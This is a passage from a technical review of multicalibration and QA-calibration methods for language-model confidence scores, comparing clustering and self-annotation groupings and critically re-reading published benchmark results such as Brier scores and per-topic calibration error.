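where $N$ is the bell-curve density. Detommaso and colleagues gave the mixture the reduced embedding together with the raw score of the model's most likely answer. Two medical questions can therefore land in different clusters if one answer scored 0.9 and the other 0.3. This can help GCULR, which makes only one adjustment per group, to treat high-scoring and low-scoring medical answers differently.

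The last step chooses the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln L.$$

Here $m$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of questions and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. More clusters fit the data better but add parameters, and the best number of clusters is the one that gives the lowest BIC. With 21 coordinates and no restriction on their shape, clusters add 253 parameters each, so with 5,000 questions an extra cluster has to raise $\ln L$ by about 1,080 to lower the BIC.

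No step of the clustering uses the labels for correct and incorrect answers. BIC favours clusters that describe the texts and scores well, whether or not they also pick out errors. Detommaso and colleagues say that their approach follows research on finding the blind spots of image models, but the algorithms in that research usually cluster on the errors as well as on the embeddings. The team also tried reducing the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE, and using other embedding models, and reached similar conclusions.

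### Overlapping clusters from the question alone

In October 2026 Fedorova and colleagues used the same embedding model but changed most of the other steps. They embedded only the question and its answer options, up to 512 tokens, and left out the raw score. They then reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions with PCA, which describes each text by its position along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. PCA places a new question with a fixed matrix multiplication, whereas UMAP must search for a suitable position.

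Their clusters have a simpler shape, with no correlation between coordinates, so each takes only 41 parameters. With 5,000 questions, an extra cluster has to raise $\ln L$ by only about 175, which allows more and smaller clusters. They tried between 2 and 60 clusters and ended up with 39 for MMLU, 42 for MMLU-Pro, 27 for TriviaQA and 37 for PopQA.

They fitted all of this on a separate sample of questions and froze it before calibration. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a split. The method clusters answers by an uncertainty score and sets a threshold for each cluster. Its performance guarantee holds exactly in every cluster if the clusters and thresholds come from different data. Using the same data for both adds an error term.

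A question joins cluster $k$ if its probability $r_k$ is at least the average of $r_k$ over the sample. That average is the cluster's share of the questions, so the threshold is low. If chemistry, physics and biology each hold 3% of the questions, a question with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 joins all three. Every question joins at least one cluster, because the thresholds add up to 1 and so do the question's probabilities.

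On MMLU, 37.7% of the questions belong to more than one group. Questions belong to 1.52 groups on average, or about 2.4 among those that overlap. An average group holds about 4% of the questions. With 5,000 labelled answers and ten score bins, that leaves about 20 labels in each bin of an average group, so the standard error of the bin's estimated accuracy can be as high as 0.11. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) handles small clusters by adding a penalty that pulls each cluster's correction towards the correction for the whole data set, so the two differ only when there is good evidence for it in the cluster's own data.

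### Do the clusters match subjects, and do they match errors?

Every MMLU question has a subject label, so Fedorova and colleagues could compare their clusters with the subjects. They assigned each question to its most likely cluster and measured agreement by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score was 0.614. It could not have reached 1 because MMLU has 57 subjects and there were only 39 clusters. Much of the merging was sensible. For example, one cluster contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions.

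They also tested the overlapping groups that the calibration uses. On average, membership in a group shared 0.127 bits of information with the subject, compared with 0.011 bits after they shuffled the subject labels. The maximum possible for groups of this size is about 0.24 bits on average, so the subject accounts for roughly half of the uncertainty about membership.

The clusters follow subjects, but they may not follow errors in the confidence score. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" have similar embeddings, though a small model is more likely to answer the first correctly. If the model gives both answers the same score, a geography cluster cannot separate them.

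Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested how well embeddings reveal miscalibration. They used 48 pairs of a model and a data set, from 12 open models and four data sets, three of exam questions and one of human preferences between chatbot replies. For each question, they averaged $y-f(x)$ over similar questions. They called the region where this average was above 0.05 underconfident and the region where it was below −0.05 overconfident. They then checked on held-out data whether the worse of the two regions had a larger calibration error than the whole data set.

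When similarity was measured by the model's internal representation of the question, the worse region had a larger error in 58% of the pairs. In the rest, the method found no region worse than average. It mostly picked up general overconfidence that plain calibration can repair.

Their alternative is to learn a representation from the errors. Opposite errors in one neighbourhood cancel, so they trained a small network to rearrange the questions to make the squared local average errors as large as possible. They added a penalty for neighbourhoods with too few questions, because otherwise the network could isolate each question and the local average would reflect only that question's outcome. Using the learned representation, they found a worse region in 80% of the pairs. On MMLU-Pro, the original representation grouped questions largely by subject, while the learned one separated them more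 clearly by the direction of the error.

The 58% figure makes it unsafe to assume that clusters of similar questions will contain similar errors. It does not measure either clustering method, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used different embeddings and averaged over neighbours instead of fitting a mixture.

Learning from errors requires labelled answers before calibration starts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had between about 12,000 and 193,000 examples per data set and used 80% of them for training. A search guided by labels can also find patterns that are not there. As a control, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the whole search with shuffled labels on six of the pairs, 20 times each. The excess error in the worse region averaged between 0 and 0.063, against 0.049 to 0.135 with the real labels. The excess error was higher with the real labels for all six pairs, but for two of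 them the shuffled labels still produced nearly half as much.

### Self-annotation

In self-annotation, a language model replies to questions about a prompt or its answer, and the replies determine which groups the answer belongs to. Detommaso and colleagues suggest yes-or-no questions that each define one group, such as whether the prompt requires at least high-school knowledge, involves mathematics or is ambiguous. The same technique works on a model's written reasoning.

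To get a list of groups for their experiments, they showed questions from the data sets to the language model StableBeluga2 and asked it for a classification system with overlapping categories, which it then sorted into broader areas. The result has 23 categories in seven areas:

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Subject-based knowledge | Humanities; social sciences; natural sciences; formal sciences; professional knowledge |
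| Mathematical reasoning | Basic arithmetic; algebra; geometry; advanced mathematics; statistical and probabilistic reasoning |
| Logical and critical thinking | Problem solving; inferential reasoning; analytical reasoning |
| Factual accuracy and misconceptions | Common misconceptions; fact-checking; controversial and sensitive topics |
| General knowledge and trivia | Cultural literacy; historical facts; scientific facts |
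| Applied knowledge | Real-world application; hypothetical scenarios |
| Interdisciplinary | Cross-disciplinary questions; integrative reasoning |

Some of these categories look more useful than others. A model might plausibly give a confident wrong answer to a question that invites a common misconception. It is harder to see how "problem solving" differs from "analytical reasoning", or why scores should err differently on the two. The list has no category for ambiguous questions, although one of the suggested yes-or-no questions was about ambiguity.

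The experiment's prompt told the model that it was designed to categorise questions accurately, then listed all the categories and asked which of them the question fell into, instead of asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers kept the categories to which the model gave the most confidence.

Choosing from a list takes one call instead of 23, but it is a different task from answering 23 separate questions. Take a word problem that uses algebra to split a restaurant bill. Asked separately, a model could give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for algebra, for problem solving and for real-world application. When it chooses from a list, the three categories have to share a total probability of 1, and one may be left out just because the others also fit. The list also has no option for "none of these". The results therefore give little evidence of how well separate yes-or-no questions would work.

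MMLU questions already have subject labels. Detommaso and colleagues asked the model to simplify these subjects into fewer, overlapping categories and to match each original subject to the new ones, then corrected the matching by hand. They formed the calibration groups from the model's own annotations but measured calibration error on 16 topics based on the data set's labels, such as law, medicine and engineering. This is a fair test of whether imperfect annotations can still improve calibration on the real topics.

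Annotation errors can weaken the correction out of proportion to their number. In the earlier example, 500 mathematics answers and 500 geography answers all had a score of 0.8, but 60% of the mathematics answers and 100% of the geography answers were correct. Suppose the annotating model puts 100 of each in the wrong group, regardless of whether the answers are correct. The "mathematics" group then contains 400 mathematics answers and 100 geography answers, and 68% of the group's answers are correct. In the other group, 92% are correct. After calibration, the real mathematics answers have an average score of 0.73, so the gap between their score and their accuracy shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.13. Getting one annotation in five wrong therefore loses nearly two thirds of the benefit. Both annotated groups are still perfectly calibrated, so checking only those groups would not reveal the remaining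 error.

### Clusters and annotations compared

Annotated groups are easier to interpret than clusters because each one starts from a description in words, while a cluster is a region of the embedding space that someone has to name afterwards. Fedorova and colleagues chose names based on each cluster's most typical words and representative questions, and used them only for display.

Such names can mislead. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) showed 15 people 40 sets of images, most of them from two algorithms designed to find groups on which an object detector does badly. For each set, the participants described where they thought the detector failed, and the researchers tested the descriptions on new images. The algorithms' sets led to correct descriptions more often than random samples of errors did. But different people often described the same set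 differently, and descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Text clusters may be easier to name than sets of images, but a cluster that looks coherent still has to be checked separately for errors.

Annotation also makes it easier to add a group for a known risk. For example, a pharmacy could annotate each question in its existing calibration set for whether it concerns a drug dose, without needing new correctness labels. Clustering offers no direct way to request such a group, but it can find groups that nobody thought to ask about.

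Grouping answers by embeddings takes much less computation than self-annotation. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) reports that UAE-Large-V1 has a few hundred million parameters. StableBeluga-13B, one of the models Detommaso and colleagues used, has 13 billion, so it needs tens of times more computation to read the same text. The annotation prompt is also longer because it includes every category. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoided a separate embedding model by taking the internal representation from the same pass that produced the confidence score.

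Detommaso and colleagues list the extra delay as another disadvantage of annotation. When the groups depend only on the question, annotation can run while the model is still writing its answer, which avoids much of the delay. Annotation questions about the answer have to wait until it is finished. Clusters that include the raw score also have to wait, but only for the score, and assigning an answer to a cluster then takes only a short calculation.

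The quality of annotations depends on the model that makes them. Fedorova and colleagues measured this for groups based on answers to questions about the reasoning text. On MMLU-Pro, adding these groups to the topic clusters lowered the Brier score by 0.024 when Gemma4-31B answered the questions, but by only 0.008 when the smaller Qwen3-4B did. Clusters depend on the embedding model, though Detommaso and colleagues found that changing that model made little difference to their conclusions.

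Either approach can produce groups that are unrelated to errors. In the MMLU experiment with annotated topics, GCULR used the groups and LS did not, yet their calibration errors differed by at most 0.0004 on any of the 16 topics. The annotations apparently added almost nothing to a simple rescaling of the score. IGLB used the same annotations and had a lower error than LS on all 16 topics, but it also corrects different ranges of the score separately, so the annotations may not account for all of the improvement.

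No direct comparison settles whether embedding clusters or self-annotations give better scores. Detommaso and colleagues report results for the clusters mainly as Brier score and accuracy on six data sets, and for the annotations as calibration error on the MMLU topics. A fair test would apply one algorithm to the same answers with each set of groups and report the same measures. It could also include a third run with both sets together.

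## Benchmark experiments with short answers

Detommaso and colleagues presented the first test of multicalibration on language model answers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Earlier that year, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, had recalibrated scores separately within groups, but without the overlapping groups that multicalibration allows.

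The test used four models that have long been superseded. StableBeluga-13B, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-base has about 250 million. All four answered questions from six datasets: BigBench (a mixed collection of tasks), MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and TriviaQA.

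Every question came with several possible answers. For TriviaQA, the model itself generated the four options. Detommaso and colleagues computed a raw score for each option and kept the one with the highest score, so they used the same score to choose the answer and as the confidence in it. This alone makes overconfidence likely, because if the scores contain random errors, the highest score tends to have a positive error.

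The experiments use a random 80% of the data for calibration and the remaining 20% for testing. The main results use the True/False score and the embedding clusters. All figures are averages over the four models.

### How IGLB differs from IGHB

IGHB corrects one cell at a time, and a small cell may hold only a handful of labels. IGLB (iterative grouped linear binning) works on larger sets. It looks at all answers in a group with a score of at most $p$, or all those with a score of at least $p$, instead of those with a score of exactly $p$. In each round it picks the set $S$ with the largest value of

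$$\Pr[x\in S]\;\big(\mathbb{E}[y-f(x)\mid x\in S]\big)^2.$$

If a group has 500 labelled answers spread evenly over ten score levels, each cell has 50 labels, and the five lowest levels together have 250. The standard error of the share of correct answers is at most about 0.07 for a single cell and 0.03 for the five levels combined.

For exact multicalibration, the change makes no difference. If the average error is zero for all answers scored up to 0.5, and also for all answers scored up to 0.6, it must be zero for answers scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Moving the two levels closer together shows that the average error is zero at every score, provided the share of correct answers varies continuously with the score.

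With a tolerance, the two versions do differ, because a wide set dilutes an isolated error. Suppose a cell with a share $w$ of all answers has an error $\delta$, and the rest of a set with total share $W$ has none. The weighted squared error of the set is then

$$W\Big(\frac{w\delta}{W}\Big)^2=\frac{w}{W}\;w\delta^2.$$

If only the fifth of the ten levels is wrong, the smallest wide set that contains it has five levels, and the set's weighted error is a fifth of the single cell's. IGLB therefore corrects a real error in the middle of the scale more slowly. The wider sets also shrink chance errors in single cells by the same factor, which is why they reduce overfitting.

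A wide set contains different scores, so moving them all by the same amount may not correct them all. IGLB instead fits the shift and slope of LS within the set. Suppose half the answers in a set have score 0.7, of which 60% are correct, and half have score 0.9, of which 70% are correct. The best constant shift is −0.15, which gives 0.55 and 0.75, each still off by 0.05. A shift of 0.13 and a slope of 0.33 on the log-odds give 0.6 and 0.7, which match the fractions of correct answers.

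Two rules stop the procedure early. IGLB holds back part of the calibration set as validation data. If a correction doesn't lower the Brier score on that data, IGLB discards the correction and stops. It also stops if the chosen set holds less than a minimum share of the answers. Either rule ends the whole run, even if another group still has an error that a further round could have corrected.

IGLB also drops IGHB's test of whether every group is within the tolerance $\alpha$. IGLB's stopping rules don't guarantee multicalibrated output, even on the calibration set, although Detommaso and colleagues describe the output as multicalibrated.

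### Brier scores against plain calibration

| Dataset | Raw | HB | LS | IGHB | IGLB | GCULR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.3242 | 0.2444 | 0.2459 | 0.2588 | 0.2416 | 0.2432 |
| MMLU | 0.3045 | 0.2300 | 0.2281 | 0.2517 | 0.2254 | 0.2239 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2608 | 0.2357 | 0.2360 | 0.2517 | 0.2360 | 0.2354 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4762 | 0.2043 | 0.2036 | 0.3051 | 0.2016 | 0.2047 |
| MathQA | 0.3767 | 0.1728 | 0.1727 | 0.1898 | 0.1727 | 0.1728 |
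| TriviaQA | 0.2802 | 0.2026 | 0.2008 | 0.2078 | 0.1974 | 0.1976 |

All the raw scores did worse than a constant score of 0.5 would have. Plain calibration produced most of the improvement, with the better of HB and LS accounting for about 95% or more of it on every dataset. On MMLU, LS lowered the Brier score by 0.0764 with two fitted parameters and no groups. GCULR, the best method with groups, lowered it by a further 0.0042.

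The largest advantage of any grouped method over the better plain method in this table is 0.0042, on MMLU. The advantage is 0.0034 on TriviaQA, 0.0028 on BigBench, 0.0020 on TruthfulQA, 0.0003 on OpenBookQA and zero on MathQA. These numbers look smaller than the corrections that produced them because the Brier score squares errors. For example, removing an error of 0.065 from every confidence score would lower the Brier score by 0.0042.

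The abstract reports "substantial improvements" in calibration and accuracy over existing methods. That description is fair for the gain over raw scores but generous for the gain over HB and LS. Fedorova and colleagues later measured larger gains over HB with a newer model, Qwen3-8B: 0.010 to 0.034 with topic clusters alone.

Detommaso and colleagues also write that HB and LS consistently do worse than IGLB and GCULR. Their results support this only on BigBench, MMLU and TriviaQA. On OpenBookQA, HB did slightly better than IGLB, and on TruthfulQA, both HB and LS did better than GCULR. On MathQA, the four methods were within 0.0001 of one another.

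The experiments also measured classification accuracy, which is how often a score above or below 0.5 correctly predicts whether the answer is right. On MMLU, it rose from 49.6% for the raw score to 63.0% with LS, 63.4% with IGLB and 63.8% with GCULR. On TruthfulQA, HB had the highest accuracy, at 70.0%.

### Why unmodified IGHB did badly

IGHB had a higher Brier score than HB on all six datasets, even though it had the groups to work with and HB did not. On four of them its score was above 0.25, so a constant 0.5 would have beaten it. Detommaso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and they tested two of their remedies separately:

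| Dataset | IGHB | Linear corrections only | Wider sets only | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.2588 | 0.2521 | 0.2428 | 0.2416 |
| MMLU | 0.2517 | 0.2597 | 0.2269 | 0.2254 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2517 | 0.2583 | 0.2372 | 0.2360 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3051 | 0.3421 | 0.2043 | 0.2016 |
| MathQA | 0.1898 | 0.2000 | 0.1730 | 0.1727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2078 | 0.2243 | 0.1977 | 0.1974 |

The wider sets account for between 92% and 98% of IGLB's gain over IGHB. Linear corrections without wider sets made the scores worse on five datasets but improved them on BigBench, although Detommaso and colleagues state the harm as a general result. They explain that scores within a single bin are almost equal, so there is no real trend for a slope to fit and adding one only creates a way to overfit.

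The last few per cent of the gain still affect the comparison with plain calibration. On TruthfulQA, wider sets alone reach 0.2043, the same as HB and slightly worse than LS, so IGLB's small lead there depends on the other changes. No run isolates the two stopping rules, so their contribution is unknown.

Overfitting may not be the main reason for IGHB's poor results. Estimating a cell's share of correct answers, $q$, from $n$ labels adds about $q(1-q)/n$ to the Brier score on new answers. IGHB's Brier score on TruthfulQA is 0.10 worse than HB's, and overfitting would explain that gap only if a typical cell had about two labels.

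The results with other raw scores suggest that IGHB often stopped too soon rather than overfitting. With the multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, it lowered the Brier score only from 0.2713 to 0.2661, while HB reached 0.2044. With inverse perplexity, IGHB's classification accuracy on MMLU, OpenBookQA and MathQA matched the raw score's to four decimal places, whereas overfitting would have pushed at least some answers' scores across the 0.5 threshold.

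A loose tolerance would produce this pattern. IGHB's tolerance is loosest for small groups, so large errors can remain in small clusters. Wider sets would help in this case too. Their weighted errors are larger when the errors at neighbouring levels are in the same direction, as happens when a model is overconfident throughout.

Whatever the cause, this result is not inherent in IGHB. In Fedorova and colleagues' experiments, IGHB with topic clusters beat HB on all four datasets, and its Brier score was within 0.005 of IGLB's.

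### MathQA and the constant score

Calibration lowered the Brier score on MathQA from 0.3767 to 0.1727, the second-largest improvement of the six, but the calibrated confidence scores carry almost no information.

A constant score equal to the share correct $q$ has a Brier score of $q(1-q)$ and a classification accuracy equal to the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. On MathQA, HB, LS, IGLB and GCULR all had an accuracy of 77.79%. A constant score with that accuracy would have a Brier score of

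$$0.7779\times0.2221=0.1728.$$

The figures are averages over four models with slightly different accuracies. Subtracting the variance of the accuracies, $0.0085^2\approx0.0001$, to account for this gives 0.1727. The spread of 0.0085 in accuracy across models implies a spread of about $(2\times0.7779-1)\times0.0085=0.0047$ in the Brier score of a constant, which matches the spread that Detommaso and colleagues report for all four methods.

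MathQA questions have five options, so a model that guesses is right 20% of the time. These models were apparently right about 22% of the time, and the calibrated scores were all close to 0.22. Those scores correctly show that the models are unreliable on these questions overall, which is useful, but they don't help a reader tell which answers are right. A grouping could have shown an advantage here only if it picked out questions on which the models did better than guessing.

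Something similar happened on TruthfulQA with inverse perplexity, where LS, IGLB and GCULR all had an accuracy of 74.53%. If all the answers fell on the same side of 0.5, as the matching accuracies suggest, a constant score for each model would have had a Brier score of about 0.187. HB (0.1912) and LS (0.1898) were worse than that, and IGLB (0.1857) and GCULR (0.1844) were slightly better. GCULR beat LS by 0.0054, but it beat the constant score by only about half as much. Including the constant score as a baseline would have made both cases obvious.

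### Results with other raw scores

Detommaso and colleagues repeated the comparison with inverse perplexity and the multiple-choice score. Methods that use groups had their largest advantage in the study on TriviaQA with inverse perplexity, where GCULR reached 0.1795 and HB, the better plain method, reached 0.1876. This is the only one of the 18 combinations of dataset and raw score in which IGHB beat HB.

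In other combinations the groups gave no advantage. With the multiple-choice score, LS had the lowest Brier score on OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, by margins of 0.0002 or less. With inverse perplexity on OpenBookQA, HB had the lowest Brier score, 0.2213, although the published table marks GCULR's 0.2224 as the best.

The choice of raw score often mattered more than the groups. On MMLU, LS applied to the multiple-choice score reached 0.2076, well below the 0.2239 for GCULR applied to the True/False score. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figures were 0.1807 and 0.1976. Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves, because the raw score also determines which option counts as the model's answer. Developers with access to token probabilities would still benefit from comparing several raw scores before building groups.

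### Calibration error on MMLU topics

Multicalibration is meant to reduce calibration errors within groups, which the Brier score over a whole dataset measures only indirectly. The experiment with self-annotated groups is a more direct test because it measures gASCE on the 16 true MMLU topics. The table omits GCULR, whose results almost match those of LS.

| Topic | Raw | HB | LS | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
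| Business | 0.0645 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0189 | 0.0068 |
| Computer science | 0.0824 | 0.0241 | 0.0366 | 0.0350 | 0.0254 |
| Engineering | 0.1331 | 0.0679 | 0.0562 | 0.0676 | 0.0523 |
| Ethics | 0.1775 | 0.0703 | 0.0214 | 0.0754 | 0.0189 |
| History | 0.0240 | 0.0239 | 0.0251 | 0.0178 | 0.0195 |
| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0477 | 0.0096 | 0.0422 | 0.0085 |
| Mathematics | 0.1586 | 0.0264 | 0.0252 | 0.0555 | 0.0231 |
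| Medicine | 0.0623 | 0.0547 | 0.0070 | 0.0198 | 0.0064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0257 | 0.0349 | 0.0322 | 0.0204 | 0.0300 |
| Philosophy | 0.0704 | 0.0280 | 0.0208 | 0.0312 | 0.0181 |
| Political science | 0.0793 | 0.0223 | 0.0473 | 0.0425 | 0.0439 |
| Psychology | 0.0445 | 0.0104 | 0.0119 | 0.0144 | 0.0118 |
| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0330 | 0.0678 | 0.0808 | 0.0643 |
| Science | 0.0923 | 0.0075 | 0.0076 | 0.0244 | 0.0056 |
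| Security | 0.1492 | 0.0329 | 0.0377 | 0.0845 | 0.0237 |
| Social science | 0.0707 | 0.0226 | 0.0204 | 0.0296 | 0.0127 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

IGLB has the lowest error on 10 topics, HB on four and IGHB on two. The square roots of the mean errors give typical gaps between score and accuracy of 0.30 for the raw score, 0.18 for HB, 0.16 for LS and 0.15 for IGLB. Here too, plain calibration accounts for most of the improvement, since LS alone achieves 94% of IGLB's reduction in mean error.

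A few bad results raise HB's mean error considerably. On ethics, its average error is 0.070, with a spread across models of 0.090. Since errors cannot be negative, four errors with that average can have a spread that large only if one is far above the others. For example, three models with an error of 0.025 and one with 0.205 would give these figures. HB's errors on law and medicine show the same pattern.

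Some of the remaining error is probably noise from the test set. If the experiment used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, a one-fifth test split would contain about 175 answers per topic on average. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured error of about 0.013 at that sample size. Topics differ in size, so a high error for one, such as religion, may partly reflect a small number of questions.

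Three claims in the paper are stronger than these figures support. Detommaso and colleagues write that all methods reduce the error compared with the raw score, but on miscellaneous questions only IGHB did so, and on history LS and GCULR slightly increased it. In the appendix, they write that IGLB achieved the lowest error on nearly all topics, but it did so on only 10 of 16. They also write that the methods that use annotations substantially outperform those that do not. IGLB did better on average, but GCULR only matched LS, and IGHB was worse than both methods without annotations.

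A run of IGLB with a single group that contains every answer would show how much of its advantage comes from the topics.

### Spread across models and tests of the difference

Detommaso and colleagues report a standard deviation with every average. On MMLU, IGLB has an average Brier score of 0.2254 with a standard deviation of 0.0084, and LS has 0.2281 with 0.0093. These deviations measure how much the four models differ from one another, and a model that is hard to calibrate with one method is also hard to calibrate with the other. So although the deviations are much larger than the gap of 0.0027 between the methods, they do not show that the gap is due to chance.

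Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. His advice concerns comparisons of two models, but it applies equally to two confidence scores for the same answer. For scores $f_1$ and $f_2$, the difference in squared error is

$$(f_1-y)^2-(f_2-y)^2=(f_1-f_2)(f_1+f_2-2y).$$

The two methods' squared errors on an answer differ little when their scores are close, even if both scores are far from $y$. Suppose there are 2,800 test answers with scores around 0.7, of which 70% are correct, and the two methods' scores differ by 0.05 on each answer, sometimes up and sometimes down. The standard error of the difference in Brier score is about 0.005 if the two Brier scores are treated as independent, and about 0.0009 if they are paired by answer. GCULR's lead of 0.0042 over LS on MMLU would then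 be less than one standard error without pairing and more than four with it. For comparisons between models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing combined with averaging over repeated predictions can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

This test needs the individual scores, not just the published averages and deviations. Pooling the four models' results would also require care, because the models answered the same questions and may fail on the same ones. For related results, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which was three times as large as the ordinary one on one reading benchmark.

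A paired test on these answers would show whether a gain is real for these four models. With only four models, it is harder to establish whether the gain extends to others. Even if a grouped method beat LS on all four, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, because two equally good methods would produce a clean sweep for one or the other one time in eight by chance.

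## Calibration within separate regions of questions and answers

QA-calibration assigns every question-and-answer pair to exactly one region, so running HB once in each region can replace the IGHB loop. The method first appeared in October 2024 in *β-calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, and Manggala and colleagues published a revised version of the paper under the name QA-calibration at a machine-learning conference in 2025.

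Let $s(x)$ be the region that contains the pair $x$. QA-calibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid f(x)=p,\;s(x)=s]=p\quad\text{for every region } s \text{ and every } p,$$

which is multicalibration for groups that do not overlap. Scores that meet this condition are also calibrated over any combination of whole regions, and therefore over all answers. A topic that cuts across regions has no such protection. Chemistry answers spread over three regions could be overconfident in all of them, as long as other answers in those regions offset the error.

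### Building the regions

The small language model DistilBERT turns each question-answer pair into 768 numbers. A kd-tree then splits the pairs at the median of the first number, splits each half at its own median of the second number, and so on. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ regions with about the same number of pairs in each, and depth 0 is plain calibration.

Each level of the tree uses the next number in the embedding. A tree of depth 7 therefore has 128 regions but uses only the first seven of the 768 numbers, and the order of the numbers has no particular meaning. Two question-answer pairs in the same region can differ widely in the other 761 numbers, although Manggala and colleagues describe the regions as sets of similar pairs that lie near each other in the embedding space.

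The regions only partly match recognisable topics. Manggala and colleagues show four question-and-answer pairs from each of three random regions of a depth-7 tree for OpenBookQA. One region is about water (storms, tides, the Great Lakes, floods) and another is mostly about animals. They suggest that the third, which mixes organ failure, combustion, forces and bees, reflects the form of the question. A user who asks about animals would therefore get scores from several regions, each of which also covers other subjects. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) instead uses hand-chosen features, such as table size and query complexity, and argues that these are easier to interpret than embeddings.

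### QA binning

QA binning runs HB in each region, using bins with equal numbers of calibration answers instead of a fixed grid of scores. The user sets a minimum number of labels per bin, $m$, and a region with $n_s$ labels gets $n_s/m$ bins, rounded down. With $m=50$, a region with 500 labels gets ten bins. A region with 90 labels gets one, so all its answers receive the same score regardless of their raw scores.

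Many answers have the same stated confidence, and the method breaks these ties by adding tiny random numbers. Two answers in the same region with the same stated confidence can therefore fall into different bins and get slightly different scores.

The tree also records the lowest and highest value of each number it splits on. A new question-answer pair outside these limits belongs to no region, so a fallback calibrator fitted to all the labelled answers is used instead. Very few test pairs needed the fallback.

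### Scaling QA binning

Small regions give noisy estimates, so scaling QA binning first fits a curve that shares information between regions. It uses half of the calibration set to fit

$$\text{new log-odds}=(a+u_s)+(b+v_s)\,f(x).$$

All regions share the shift $a$ and slope $b$, while $u_s$ and $v_s$ are adjustments for region $s$. The fit pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the region's data support them, so a region with few labels stays close to the common curve.

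The method then applies the curve to the other half of the calibration set and runs QA binning on the fitted values instead of the labels. An average of fitted values such as 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68 is much less noisy than an average of labels such as 1, 0 and 1. But any error in the curve carries over to the final scores.

Manggala and colleagues also tested a pooled version that leaves out the adjustments $u_s$ and $v_s$, so labels affect the scores only through a single curve shared by all regions. If mathematics and geography answers have the same raw score but different accuracy, the pooled version gives them almost the same new score, because the regions affect only where the bins begin and end. This makes it a useful control for the hierarchical version, which includes the adjustments.

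### The guarantee

With $n$ labelled answers, the guarantee states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between score and share correct is at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2n/(m\delta)\big)}{2(m-1)}}+\nu$$

in every region and at every score at once. Here $\nu$ allows for errors in the labels and is zero if they are correct. The bound holds for any distribution of pairs, and it is as tight for rare regions as for common ones, unlike the tolerance $\alpha$ in multicalibration.

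The guarantee requires regions fixed in advance, at least $m$ labels in each region, raw scores without ties, and new pairs from the same distribution as the calibration set. Breaking ties at random adds a term that the user can make as small as they like.

A tight bound requires many labels. With 5,000 labelled answers, $m=50$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound allows a gap of 0.28. To reduce the gap to 0.1, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 labels per bin for a calibration set of 1,000, 400 for 5,000 and 500 for 20,000. These sets can then support 3, 12 and 40 bins in total, enough for 1, 4 and 13 regions with at least three bins each. A depth-7 tree for OpenBookQA would have only about 23 calibration labels per region. Three bins of seven labels each would give a bound of 0.87, which is too loose to be useful.

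Imperfect labels raise the requirement further. For a gap of 0.15, about 250 labels per bin are enough when the labels are correct. With $\nu=0.1$, more than 1,000 are needed because the sampling error then has to be below 0.05.

Scaling QA binning uses fitted values in place of labels, and the theorem is flawed for this method. The theorem defines $\nu$ by comparing the fitted values with the true accuracy at each raw score over all regions together, but the proof requires this comparison within each region. Suppose all raw scores are 0.8, with 60% of answers correct in one region and 100% in another of equal size. The pooled curve gives 0.8 everywhere, which matches the overall accuracy, so $\nu=0$. But the curve is off by 0.2 in both regions, however many labels there are. The guarantee for scaling QA binning therefore holds only if $\nu$ bounds the curve's error in each region separately.

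### The experiments

Manggala and colleagues used five datasets: BigBench (20,320 questions), MMLU (13,869), SciQ (11,609 science questions), TriviaQA (11,313) and OpenBookQA (4,835). They tested versions of Mistral and Google's Gemma that newer models have long since overtaken. In one prompt, they asked for an answer and a probability between 0 and 1. In the other, they asked for an answer and a phrase from a list of ways to express likelihood. A third model, Llama 3.1, labelled each answer according to whether it agreed with the reference answer.

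They used 20% of each dataset to build the tree, 60% to calibrate, 10% to choose settings such as the depth, and 10% to test, and repeated this with eight random splits. As baselines, they used the raw score and three plain methods: HB with equal-count bins, Platt scaling (a close relative of LS), and scaling-binning, which fits a single curve and then bins its values without regions.

The main measure is the average absolute gap between score and share correct within the regions. It uses absolute gaps, so its values are not comparable with gASCE. The table averages the published results over the two models and two prompts:

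| Dataset | Raw | HB | Scaling-binning | Platt scaling | QA binning | Scaling QA binning, pooled | Scaling QA binning, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.345 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.218 | 0.181 | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| MMLU | 0.603 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.199 | 0.166 | 0.161 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.499 | 0.462 | 0.437 | 0.330 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.223 |
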